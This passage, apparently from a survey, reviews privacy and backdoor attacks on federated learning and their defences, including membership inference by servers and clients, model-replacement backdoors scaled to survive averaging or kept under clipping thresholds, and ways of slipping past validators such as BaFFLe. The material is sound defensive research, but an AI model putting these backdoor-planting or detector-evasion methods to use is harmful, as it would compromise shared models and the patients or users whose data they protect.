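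Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on records of places people had visited, hospital discharge records from Texas and images of tissue samples. Without a defence, the best attack identified members and non-members correctly 81 per cent of the time on the location data, 74 per cent on the hospital records and 63 per cent on the images, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the location data, an average distortion of about 0.8, out of a possible 2, reduced the accuracy of every attack they tried to the level of guessing.

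MemGuard does not stop a hospital that has the weights, because it is a filter between the model and the user. The hospital can run the X-ray through its own copy of the model and read the true score of 99.9 per cent. Building the filter into the clients' software would not help much, since a client could remove it. Jia and colleagues leave white-box attacks to future work.

A federated server would also struggle to set up MemGuard. Training g requires the model's scores on records known to be in the training data, and the server has no such records, so the clients would have to train g themselves.

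### Training the model to hide its members

A defence that changes the weights reaches every client along with the model. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, put a simulated membership attacker into the training process:

min_f ( L_D(f) + λ · max_h G(h; f, D, D′) )

L_D(f) is the classifier's average loss on the training set D. The attack model h takes a record, its label and the classifier's prediction as input, and G measures how well h distinguishes D from a reference set D′ of similar records that the classifier doesn't train on. The constant λ sets the importance of privacy relative to accuracy. Training alternates between several steps that improve h and one step that updates the classifier to reduce both its errors and h's ability to distinguish D from D′. This resembles adversarial training, except that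 the simulated attacker looks for members of the training set instead of harmful changes to pixels.

On shopping records, this defence reduced the accuracy of a membership attack from 67.6 to 51.6 per cent, while the classifier's test accuracy fell from 80.1 to 76.5 per cent. On the Texas hospital records, attack accuracy fell from 63 to 51 per cent and test accuracy from 51.9 to 47.5 per cent. Ordinary regularisation, which penalises large weights, gave similar privacy on the shopping data only when it was so strong that test accuracy dropped to 32.1 per cent.

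In a federation, each client would have to set aside records for its own reference set. With 20,000 training records, attack accuracy fell from 59.2 per cent to 52.8 per cent when the reference set grew from 1,000 to 5,000 records. To reach the lower figure, a hospital might have to keep back one X-ray for every four it trains on. The more serious problem is that h receives only predictions as input. The classifier learns to make its predictions on members and non-members look alike, but the objective doesn't require its gradients to look alike.

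### Membership attacks by the server and by clients

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018), by the same researchers, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, describes an attack that uses gradients to infer membership. Stochastic gradient descent keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the training records, so the gradient of the loss on a training record tends towards zero, while the gradient on an unseen record usually stays larger. Anyone with the weights can compute this gradient for a chosen record. The attack feeds the gradient, the loss and the outputs of the model's layers to a neural network, which estimates the probability that the record was in the training data.

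They first tested the attack on centrally trained models. It was right 74.3 per cent of the time against DenseNet, a public image classifier. They give two figures for the query-only attack on the same model, 54.5 per cent in the introduction and 67.7 per cent in the results. The lower figure also appears in their adversarial regularisation paper, for a less accurate DenseNet, so 67.7 is probably the fairer comparison. Nearly all of the white-box advantage came from the gradients, since the hidden layers' outputs added almost no information beyond the final scores.

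In a federation, a client sees the joint model in each round, and the server sees every client's update separately. Either can attack passively, by following the protocol and analysing what it receives, or actively, by interfering with training. An active attacker changes the weights so that the loss on a target record x goes up:

W ← W + γ · ∂L(x)/∂W

where γ sets the size of the step. If another client has x in its training data, its local training quickly pushes the loss back down. If nobody has x, the loss tends to stay high. By repeating this over many rounds, the attacker makes the difference between members and non-members easier to detect. The server can also isolate a client by sending it only its own model instead of the joint one. That client's model then fits its own records more closely, because nobody else's updates dilute them.

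The table shows the accuracy of these attacks in a federation of four clients.

| Attacker | DenseNet, images | Shopping records |
|---|---|---|
| Client, passive | 72.2% | 65.8% |
| Client, raises the loss on target records | 76.7% | 69.8% |
| Server, passive | 79.2% | 72.4% |
| Server, raises the loss on target records | 82.1% | 75.4% |
| Server, isolates a client | 84.3% | 75.3% |
| Server, does both | 87.3% | 82.5% |

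In the image experiments, the attackers already knew 15,000 members and used them to train the attack network. The very small federation also helped them, because averaging over more clients makes a client's attack harder. On another image classifier, a passive client's attack accuracy fell from 89.0 per cent with two participants to 67.2 per cent with five. The results are therefore a warning for a federation of a few hospitals, but they are weak evidence about one with thousands of phones.

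An attacker also learns more from later rounds. On that second image classifier, a passive server reached 57.4 per cent when it observed five of the first 25 rounds, and 85.1 per cent when it observed five between the 100th and the 300th. The model mostly learns general features in early rounds and fits individual records later. A hospital that left early would therefore learn much less from its old copy than a member that stayed to the end.

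An old copy of the model may still be useful if its owner later obtains the current version. In a centralised experiment, Nasr and colleagues trained a model on one dataset, continued training it on another and gave the attacker both versions. The attacker could tell original records from later additions with 58 to 64 per cent accuracy. A former member could use the same comparison to look for patients whose records were added to the training data after it left.

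A server that sees individual updates can also try to find out which client a record came from. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple method, in which the server computes the loss of each client's local model on the record and picks the client with the lowest loss. This works best when the clients' data differ, because each local model then fits its own client's records noticeably better than the other models do. In the hospital federation, the attack could reveal which hospital treated a patient.

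Secure aggregation would prevent this kind of source inference and the passive attack on individual updates, but not the attacks by clients, which use only the joint model.

### Recent defences for federated learning

Bai, Liu and colleagues argue in *United We Defend* (2026) that defences borrowed from centralised training fail against attackers who follow the model over time. These defences mostly try to reduce overfitting in the finished model. Mixup, for example, trains on blends of two records instead of the records themselves. An attacker who has stored earlier versions of the model can compare how the loss on a record fell from round to round. Records used in training may stand out in this history even if the final model behaves the same on them as on other records.

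They also found that a defence can create a new risk when only some clients use it. Suppose hospital A uses a defence and the other four do not. The defence makes A's patients look more like people whose records nobody used in training, as intended, but less like the other hospitals' patients, because the model has learned the two groups in different ways. This may make it easier for an attacker to tell whether a patient belongs to A or to another member.

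CoFedMID, the method Bai and colleagues propose, lets a group of clients cooperate. In each round, every client in the group trains on only some classes, with as little overlap as possible, and the number of records in use falls as training goes on. The model therefore trains on each record less often and has less opportunity to memorise it. Clients bring back some particularly useful records to limit the loss of accuracy. They also add noise to their updates that cancels out across the group. Bai and colleagues tested CoFedMID on three datasets against seven attacks that use the model's history, and report that it made the attacks much weaker with only a small loss of accuracy.

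The noise protects individual updates from the server, but it cancels out in the joint model. Any protection against other clients, or against someone who obtains the finished model, must therefore come from using each record less. Unlike DP, this reduced use provides no guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Jiang and Shen (2026), in *FISGuard*, deal with an attack that needs no model outputs at all. The setting is a federation that adapts a large language model to a new task by training a small number of added weights. For a simple layer with weight matrix W, the gradient over a batch of records is

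∂L/∂W = Σ_i δ_i · h_iᵀ

where h_i is the layer's input for record i, the model's internal representation of the text, and δ_i is the error signal. Every row of this gradient is a combination of the h_i. If a batch contributes 30 representations in a space of 768 dimensions, the rows cover at most 30 of those dimensions. A server can take a candidate text, compute its representation and check how much of it lies outside the space that the rows cover. Little or nothing remains for a text from the batch, while a large part usually remains for any other text.

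Masking the model's confidence scores has no effect on this attack. Reducing overfitting doesn't reliably help either, because a record can leave this trace after a single gradient computation. FISGuard changes the layer to first project each representation into a small space. It uses public data to fix this projection before private training starts, and clients train only the weights that come after it. If the small space has 16 dimensions, a batch of 30 representations will normally span it, so members and non-members fit equally well.

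Jiang and Shen tested FISGuard with two language models and three text datasets. They measured the attack's success by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. In most settings the AUC fell to nearly 0.5, the value for random guessing, and accuracy on the task stayed close to that of the undefended model. FISGuard worked well against this attack because it removes the geometric signal that the attack relies on. But it doesn't limit how closely the trained weights fit individual records, so other attacks on the finished model may still work.

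*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, is more optimistic and finds that most membership defences improve privacy substantially with negligible loss of accuracy. Both views could be right, since a defence may do well against the attack its designers chose but badly against one that uses the model's history. Query-only attacks have received less attention in federated learning, according to *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026), and tests of DP often use weak versions of them. Low attack accuracy is therefore weak evidence of privacy unless the test gave the attacker the same access a real client would have.

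### Clients who fool other clients

Access to the weights also helps with evasion. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) studies clients who use their own copy of a model to fool other clients. For instance, someone who helps train a shared spam filter can test messages privately until one gets through, then send it to everyone else. The server can't detect this testing because it happens entirely on the attacker's device after training.

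Kim and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients and attacked with ten steps of PGD. The inside attacker was another client. The outside attacker used a separate model, trained by federated averaging from a different random start. They limited the total size of the change to each image rather than the change to each pixel, so these results are not directly comparable with most of the earlier ones for CIFAR-10.

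| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack by another client | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Each client alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Personalised models | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Federated averaging with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Personalised models with adversarial training | 66% | 48% | 62% |

With adversarial training, the outsider's attack did almost no harm, but another client could still reduce accuracy from 80 to 30 per cent. On a set of news articles labelled real or fake, the adversarially trained model kept its full accuracy of 61 per cent against the outsider but fell to zero against another client. A federation that tested its model only against outsiders would greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

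### Why personalised models may help

In ordinary federated averaging, every client uses the same model, so an input that fools the attacker's copy fools all the others. Personalisation gives each client a somewhat different model. Kim and colleagues used FedEM, which trains three shared models and gives each client its own weighted mixture of them, depending on its data. The attacker's gradient then only approximates the victim's, and a change that pushes an input across the boundary between classes in one model may not do so in another.

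pFedDef, their version with adversarial training, raised accuracy under attack by another client from 30 to 48 per cent on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than that of a single adversarially trained model. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 35 per cent, and clean accuracy stayed at 78 per cent. The clients' class boundaries, measured on attacked images, were also much further apart with pFedDef than with personalisation alone, which fits the explanation.

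However, pFedDef hides only the victim's mixing weights from an attacker, because clients train the three underlying models together. Kim and colleagues tested it against groups of three attackers who had different mixing weights and averaged their changes to an image, and pFedDef resisted these attacks well. An attacker who searched for a single change that fools all three underlying models might succeed more often.

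*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* gives a more pessimistic picture of differences between clients. Its attacker is a current or former client who knows only its own data and model. The federation uses FedProx, which adds a penalty to federated averaging to keep each client's weights close to the shared ones. Clients end up with slightly different models. The attacker makes an adversarial example x′ using its own weights w_A, hoping it will also work against the victim's weights w_V.

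The theoretical argument is short. If the loss changes smoothly with the weights, then

|ℓ(w_A; x′, y) − ℓ(w_V; x′, y)| ≤ ι · ‖w_A − w_V‖

for some constant ι. Both clients start each round from the same weights, so the distance on the right depends on how differently they train, and the paper bounds it using the difference between their mixes of classes. Clients with similar data therefore have similar models, and attacks transfer well between them. The bound doesn't prove the reverse. A large distance allows the two losses to differ but doesn't force them to, so clients with unusual data have no guarantee of safety.

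In the experiments, attacks succeeded less often as the distance between models grew, but differences in data alone gave no useful protection. The table shows results for the smaller of two networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the lowest accuracy across four transfer attacks, each of which could change a pixel by at most 8/255.

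| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, evenly split | 94.5% / below 1% | 93.5% / 78.0% | 92.6% / 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | 87.0% / below 1% | 86.1% / 45.1% | 83.6% / 49.9% |
| SVHN, evenly split | 97.8% / below 1% | 95.7% / 42.9% | 95.7% / 45.6% |
| SVHN, skewed | 95.3% / below 1% | 93.6% / 27.4% | 94.1% / 28.5% |

The new defence combines adversarial training with a filter on the input. The filter splits each image using singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, and learns to weaken the patterns that attackers can exploit. Most of the robustness in the table comes from adversarial training, and the filter usually adds a few points. The filter helped most with the bigger network on skewed CIFAR-10 data, where it raised the lowest accuracy from 45.7 to 54.1 per cent.

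Skewed data made the defended models considerably easier to fool, even though the theory suggests attacks should transfer less well between clients with different data. This is probably because adversarial training works worse on skewed data, and that outweighs any benefit from the differences between models.

The 78 per cent for evenly split CIFAR-10 data also calls for caution, because Shah and colleagues' adversarially trained federation reached only 42 per cent under a white-box attack with the same limit per pixel. The networks and training methods differed, but much of the gap probably arises because the 78 per cent was measured against a weaker, query-only attacker. In plain federated averaging, a client has the victim's exact weights, so the white-box figure is the relevant one.

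### When the model stays on a server

Query-only defences still have some value when outsiders can only query the model. The five hospitals could offer their classifier to outside clinics through a website and use MemGuard on the confidence scores. The hospitals could still attack the privacy of one another's patients, but a clinic would see only the masked scores. Query-only defences could also work against clients if they both train and use the model inside secure hardware that hides the weights from the device's owner.

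MemGuard can still reveal who was in the training data because it never changes the predicted label. In Jia and colleagues' experiment with location data, the classifier was right on 100 per cent of the training records and 60.3 per cent of new ones. An attacker who knows a record's correct label could guess "member" whenever the classifier gets it right and "non-member" otherwise. This would be correct for all members and for the 39.7 per cent of non-members that the classifier gets wrong. With equal numbers of each, the attack's accuracy is about 70 per cent, however well MemGuard disguises the scores. Reducing overfitting would make the attack less accurate, so a federation that wants to protect its patients from outsiders has reason to change the model as well as its outputs.

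Keeping the weights secret does little by itself to prevent evasion. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, an outsider who never saw the weights of an undefended CIFAR-10 model reduced its accuracy from 93 to 2 per cent. Secrecy helped more when combined with adversarial training, with accuracy at 77 per cent under the outsider's attack and 30 per cent under an attack by another client. However, the outsider used an ordinary model as its substitute, and an adversarially trained one might have produced stronger attacks.

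This protection also lasts only as long as every client keeps its copy of the model private. Five hospitals can agree by contract not to share the weights, and they will probably know who had access if a copy leaks. A company that installs the model on a hundred million phones should assume that attackers have the weights, unless the phones' hardware hides them.

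## Backdoor detection and pruning without access to the training data

Keeping a model's weights secret does little against a backdoor, because the attacker already knows the trigger. For example, a hospital that has trained the shared classifier to label any X-ray with a white square "healthy" only has to submit such an X-ray. Clipping and noise can weaken a backdoor without anyone finding it. Other defences look for the poisoned records, remove the behaviour from the model or recognise the trigger when it appears, but most rely on data that a federated server doesn't have.

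### What the centralised defences need

Data sanitisation removes poisoned records from the training data, so it needs the data itself. One version, spectral signatures, takes the model's internal representation h_j of every record in a class. Poisoned records share the trigger, so their representations tend to differ from the class mean h̄ in the same direction. The defender finds the direction v₁ in which the representations vary most and gives each record a score:

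s_j = (h_j − h̄)ᵀ v₁

Records with unusually high scores are suspicious. Another version, activation clustering, splits each class's records into two groups by their internal representations and treats the smaller group as suspicious.

Fine-pruning is applied to a trained model. Backdoor triggers often activate neurons that ordinary inputs leave dormant, so the defender runs clean data through the model, deletes the neurons with the lowest average activation and trains the remaining network on clean data to recover accuracy. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that this eliminated the backdoor in most cases where the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer. In an attack on traffic-sign recognition where any wrong answer counted as a success, the success rate fell only from 99 to 29 per cent.

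Trigger reconstruction needs the model and some clean samples. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign clean inputs to that class. An ordinary class needs a large pattern, but a backdoored one may need only a small one, such as a white square. The defender then retrains the model to ignore the pattern.

A federated server has the model but not the training data, so it cannot sanitise that data. It can still use fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse if someone supplies clean samples, but the samples should resemble the whole federation's data. If they came from a hospital that treats only adults, neurons that respond to children's X-rays would look dormant, and the server would prune them.

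In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) tested both defences on a server that did have clean data. They simulated 100 clients with non-IID data. Between 20 and 40 per cent of the clients were malicious and added a trigger to 30 per cent of their images. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success (the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class).

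| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% / 98.4% | 96.2% / 99.1% |
| Fine-pruning | 72.7% / 8.7% | 42.4% / 9.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 67.0% / 12.7% | 37.3% / 8.6% |
| SCRUB-FL | 77.9% / 4.0% | 91.2% / 3.9% |

Fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse removed most of the backdoor, but on traffic signs they also cut the model's accuracy by more than half. Wehbi and colleagues attribute this to neurons that serve both the backdoor and ordinary recognition. They ran the two defences as baselines for their own method, SCRUB-FL, and may not have tuned them as carefully.

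### Federated pruning

Clients have the data that the server lacks, so they can work out which neurons are dormant. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, proposed the following procedure for a trained model:

1. Each client runs its own data through the model and records the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, the last of the layers that detect patterns in the image.
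2. The client ranks these neurons from most to least dormant and sends the ranking to the server. If R_k^i is the position of neuron k in client i's ranking, the server computes the average position R_k = (1/N) Σ_i R_k^i over all N clients.
3. The server deletes neurons in order, starting with the most dormant, and stops when accuracy on a small validation set falls too far. A server without a validation set can ask the clients to measure accuracy.
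4. The clients train the pruned model for about ten more rounds to recover accuracy.
5. The server sets to zero every weight in the pruned layer that lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the layer's mean. This helps because a backdoor often needs extreme weights to override the evidence for the correct class.

Malicious clients also send rankings, but these give them less influence than raw activations would, because a client can report an enormous activation but can only move a neuron to one end of a list. Suppose ten clients each rank 50 neurons from most to least dormant. If nine honest clients rank a backdoor neuron first and one attacker ranks it last, its average position is 5.9, so the server still deletes it early. With four attackers the average is 20.6, and the server would probably still delete the neuron, since it deleted 30 to 40 of the 50 neurons in most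 of the experiments. Wu and colleagues also tried a majority vote, in which each client only marks each neuron "keep" or "prune".

Pruning alone was unreliable. On handwritten digits, with one attacker among ten clients, pruning by rankings brought attack success below 10 per cent in only 5 of 18 attacks, and pruning by votes did so in 7 of 18. Pruning almost removed a backdoor that turned nines into ones, but one that turned nines into fives still worked 99.9 per cent of the time. Here too, some backdoors seem to use neurons that the model needs for ordinary images.

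The full procedure did much better. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then attack success, averaged over several choices of classes.

| Data | Malicious clients | No defence | Pruning and zeroed weights | With further training as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 of 10 | 98.3% / 99.7% | 94.4% / 8.4% | 96.9% / 4.7% |
| Clothing | 1 of 10 | 88.1% / 99.7% | 82.5% / 1.9% | 86.4% / 6.4% |
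| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 10 | 72.4% / 87.6% | 71.0% / 13.0% | 71.5% / 32.7% |

Attackers take part in the extra training in step 4 and can use it to strengthen the backdoor again. With four attackers, this training raised accuracy by half a percentage point but also raised attack success from 13.0 to 32.7 per cent, so a federation that expects many attackers should probably skip it. Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who falsified their rankings or hid the backdoor in neurons that honest clients use. They report that these tactics had almost no effect, but only a tenth of the clients were malicious in those tests.

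Later results for pruning are also uneven. In *FLAIN* (2024), four of ten clients were malicious and the server held a small clean dataset. Pruning reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero on handwritten digits, but on another dataset the rate after pruning ranged from 15 to 84 per cent, depending on which classes the attacker chose.

### Data sanitisation on the clients

SCRUB-FL moves data sanitisation to the clients. In every round, software on each client uses spectral signatures and activation clustering to flag suspicious images. It then trains a small generator network to produce synthetic images like the flagged ones, and sends its weights to the server along with the ordinary update. The server averages the generators.

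After training, the server uses the averaged generator to make 1,000 images that should contain something like the trigger. It trains the classifier to assign every class equal probability on these images while keeping its correct predictions on 500 clean ones. The hospitals' classifier would then assign each class 50 per cent on a triggered X-ray instead of confidently predicting "healthy".

Attack success stayed near 4 per cent even when 40 per cent of clients were malicious. However, Wehbi and colleagues assume that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol. A hospital that controls its own computers could leave the poisoned X-rays out of the generator's training, and the server would then get no information about the trigger. The server still needs the 500 clean images, which came from the test set in the experiment.

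The generators may also create a privacy risk. Activation clustering always produces a smaller group, even in clean data, so an honest hospital's generator will be trained on images from some of its more unusual patients. Wehbi and colleagues argue that the generator captures only the general distribution of the flagged images, but offer no formal guarantee.

### Validation by clients

Clients can also check the model during training. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has a random group of clients test each new version of the combined model on their own data. Honest updates usually change the error rate for each class only slightly from one round to the next, while a new backdoor tends to cause a jump in one or a few classes. The server sends each client in the group the new model and the last 21 accepted ones. The client calculates how the error rates changed between successive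 versions and votes to reject the new model if the latest change is an outlier. If at least q clients vote to reject, the server returns to the previous model.

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe with ten validators per round. In the CIFAR-10 attack, one client taught the model to label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds, and no validator had such images. With q = 5, the validators caught every backdoor and wrongly rejected 2 to 3 per cent of clean models. A server that checked the model alone, on its own small dataset, wrongly rejected 11 to 19 per cent. Some attackers adjusted their update until it passed the same test on their own data. At most 11 per cent of these attacks got through when only clients voted, and none did when the server voted too. However, on handwritten characters, BaFFLe missed every attack when validators compared only half as many past versions of the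 model.

Malicious validators can vote to accept a backdoored model or to reject a clean one. Suppose m of n validators are malicious and a share e of the honest ones fail to notice a backdoor, perhaps because their data contains few relevant images. The quorum q must be greater than m, or the malicious clients could block clean models by themselves. It also can't exceed (1 − e)(n − m), the number of honest validators who notice the backdoor. Both conditions can hold only if

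m < n(1 − e) / (2 − e)

In the worst case that Andreina and colleagues observed, about half of the validators were wrong. With ten validators (n = 10) and that error rate (e = 0.5), the limit is 3.3, so BaFFLe can tolerate at most three malicious validators, and only with the right quorum. The seven honest validators would cast three or four votes against the backdoor, so a quorum of five would let it through. With a quorum of four, the three attackers could block a clean model whenever one honest validator made a mistake. In a federation of five hospitals, the same formula allows only one malicious member.

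Each validator also has to download 200 megabytes for twenty earlier versions of a 10-megabyte model, or about 20 megabytes with compression. This is no problem for a hospital but a lot for a phone on a mobile connection, and many current models are far larger.

### Combined model or single updates

BaFFLe works under secure aggregation because it examines only the combined model. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, which is all the server needs to compute this model. Clients can still validate the model, and the server can prune it or search it for triggers. But many different sets of updates have the same sum, so the server can't tell which client sent a malicious update.

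BaFFLe can therefore only discard a whole round. In a federation of phones, the next round will probably involve different clients, but a malicious hospital in a group of five takes part in every round and could stall training by sending a backdoor each time.

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) lets clients examine one another's models inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that hide the models from the computer's owner. A backdoored model may give normal answers on clean images, but its hidden layers still behave differently. Each client's enclave runs local data through all the models, compares the outputs of every layer and votes on which models look poisoned. The server's enclave combines the votes and merges the accepted models, so the server's operator never sees individual updates either.

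The enclaves keep the models confidential, but a malicious client can still feed false data into its own enclave to distort its vote. The server therefore sorts the clients' voting lists into two clusters, discards the smaller one and adopts the most common list in the other. If it used a simple majority vote instead, and 49 per cent of clients were malicious, a mistake by one honest client could let a poisoned model through.

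Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard detected every poisoned model and rejected no benign ones with up to 49 of 100 clients malicious, except in the first round after a random start, when the backdoor had no lasting effect. These results come from two small image datasets, so a perfect score on medical data is less certain. Checking 20 models took about 30 seconds in an enclave, which is practical for hospitals. Many phones have suitable hardware, but manufacturers usually restrict what can run on it.

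They also found that a backdoor still had an 80 per cent success rate under BaFFLe when attackers trained their update to stay close to honest ones. The test used a less mature model than most of BaFFLe's own experiments did, which may have put BaFFLe at a disadvantage.

Newer detectors have largely removed the need for clean data, but they require access to each update:

- In *Coward* (2025), the server has no data like the clients', so it uses unrelated data to plant a harmless watermark in the model. A new backdoor tends to weaken an earlier one, so the server looks for local models in which the watermark has faded.
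- *FedSurrogate* (2026) addresses the tendency of existing detectors to reject many honest clients with non-IID data. The server replaces only the suspicious layers of a malicious client's model with those of a similar trusted client.
- *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) proposes FedMAST, which computes statistical features of each client's update. It also needs a stable pseudonym for every client, which suits hospitals better than phones.

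The table compares how the main methods fare under secure aggregation and how many malicious clients they tolerate.

| Method | Works if the server sees only sums? | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Federated pruning | Yes, because the server can also sum rankings | 10% in most tests, 40% on CIFAR-10 |
| SCRUB-FL | In principle, because it only averages | Up to 40%, if they follow the protocol |
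| BaFFLe | Yes | At most 3 of 10 validators, by calculation |
| CrowdGuard | Yes, but only with enclaves | Up to 49% |
| FedSurrogate | No | Less than half, by assumption |

If rankings are summed in secret, a malicious client could give a neuron position 5,000 in a list of 50, and the server would receive only the distorted total. To prevent this, clients would have to prove that their numbers are within the allowed range.

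### Checking inputs at prediction time

Some defences leave the model alone and look for the trigger in each input. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend copies of an incoming image with various other images and classify all the blends. Blending should change the model's answers for an ordinary X-ray and make them less certain. A white square usually survives the blending, so a triggered X-ray keeps getting a confident "healthy". For each blend, STRIP computes the entropy of the model's class probabilities:

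H = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. STRIP then averages H over all the blends. If the model gives a blend 60 per cent for "pneumonia" and 40 for "healthy", H is 0.97. If it gives 99.9 per cent for "healthy", H is only about 0.01. The system flags an X-ray whose average falls below a set threshold.

STRIP needs hardly any adaptation for federated learning because it doesn't depend on how the model was trained. Each hospital can run it with a few clean X-rays of its own. An attacker who holds the weights can't switch STRIP off the way a client could switch off MemGuard, because the potential victim runs the filter. However, the attacker can test triggers privately until one gets through.

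The method also assumes that the trigger works on almost any image and survives blending. A semantic backdoor that responds to the look of one scanner's images might not survive blending, which changes that look. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), STRIP detected none of 20 triggered images. That attack changed the network's structure, which a federated client normally can't do because the server decides the structure and accepts only new weights.

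## What clipping and noise guarantee against malicious clients and membership inference

With clipping and noise, the server treats honest and malicious clients alike, so it doesn't need to detect an attack. Most other backdoor defences rely on detecting a sign of one, such as a dormant neuron, a suspicious image or a jump in one class's error rate. The mathematics that hides individual clients also limits what malicious clients can achieve.

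### The server's algorithm

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, added client-level DP to federated averaging. If all N clients count equally, a round has five steps:

1. Sample: the server picks each client independently with probability q, so m = qN clients take part on average.
2. Train: each chosen client k trains on its own data, which gives an update u_k.
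3. Clip: any update longer than c shrinks to length c.
4. Average and add noise: the server computes

   w_{t+1} = w_t + (1/m) · Σ_k u_k + noise

   where the noise on each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation σ = z · c / m.
5. Track the budget: an accountant, which is a running calculation, works out the total ε so far for a chosen δ. The server stops training when ε reaches its limit.

One client can move the average by at most c/m, where c is the clipping limit and m is the expected number of clients. The noise on each weight has a standard deviation of z times this maximum, where z is the noise multiplier. With c = 1, m = 1,000 and z = 1, the maximum and the standard deviation are both 0.001. The server divides by the expected number of clients because dividing by the actual number would let one client's presence change the weight of everyone else's update.

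Adding up ε over thousands of rounds would give a total too large to be useful, so McMahan and colleagues used a tighter accountant that uses the random sampling of clients. An attacker doesn't know which rounds a given client joined, and most rounds contain nothing from that client. With a million clients, 1,000 of them in each round and z = 1, ε is 1.17 after one round and only 1.28 after 1,000 rounds. With 10,000 clients in each round and the same z, ε is 3.06 after 1,000 rounds and 8.49 after 10,000.

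A next-word prediction model was trained with clipping and noise on data from 763,430 users, with about 5,000 in each round. It had a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 4.6 with δ = 10⁻⁹ and was as accurate as a model trained without noise.

In their version, each client clips its own update before sending it. This is enough for privacy, because an honest client protects itself. A malicious client would skip clipping, so the server has to clip the updates itself to protect against attackers. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes a trusted server that does so. Under secure aggregation, clients would have to supply a cryptographic proof that their updates are within the limit.

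### From privacy to backdoors

Researchers soon tried clipping and noise against backdoors. In the first results, reported in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), client-level DP weakened the backdoor only at settings that also made the model much less accurate on its main task. Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did because the attack depended on an update with a very large norm.

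The update is long because the attacker has to overcome the averaging. Suppose 30 clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, and one of them wants to replace the shared model w_t with a backdoored model w*. Averaging divides each client's change by 30, so the attacker sends 30 · (w* − w_t). Honest updates are small late in training, so the new shared model ends up close to w*. Clipping each update to length c = 3 prevents the attacker from moving the average by more than 0.1 in one round.

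Sun, Kairouz and colleagues were more optimistic in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round, one of them malicious. The attacker wanted the model to classify sevens written by certain people as ones. The attacker knew the clipping threshold and trained the backdoor to stay within it, so clipping would not distort the malicious update.

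In most rounds, 90 per cent of the honest updates had a norm below 2, so clipping at a threshold of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. It stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) reports that the backdoor's success rate fell from 89 to 5 per cent. A threshold of 5 was not enough by itself, but adding a little Gaussian noise weakened the backdoor further. Sun and colleagues called this combination weak DP.

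These are measured effects of particular attacks. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker might find a more damaging update of the same length, or spread the attack more effectively over several rounds. A DP guarantee would also cover those attacks, but only with enough noise.

### The limit on membership tests

A membership test takes a trained model and outputs "member" or "non-member". Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it labels "member", and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it labels "member".

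Let D be the training data with the target's data included and D′ the same data without it. Let M be the set of all models for which the test answers "member". The TPR is then P[A(D) ∈ M], and the FPR is P[A(D′) ∈ M]. The definition of DP applies to any set of outcomes, including M, so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

*That which we call private* (2019) uses this inequality to bound the advantage of membership attacks. At ε = 1 and with negligible δ, a test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent can identify at most about 2.7 per cent of members, so a "member" result is weak evidence of membership.

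A second inequality comes from applying the definition to the models for which the test answers "non-member", with D and D′ swapped:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

The second bound matters when ε is large and the first no longer rules anything out. The table combines the two bounds, again for negligible δ. The last column assumes that half of the tested records are members.

| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest overall accuracy |
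|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% |
| 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 5.8 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

At ε = 4.6, the value for the next-word prediction model, the inequalities would still allow a nearly perfect membership test. Real attacks may be much less accurate, as they were in Naseri and colleagues' experiments at ε = 5.8. But at such values, the evidence of protection comes almost entirely from experiments rather than from the formal guarantee.

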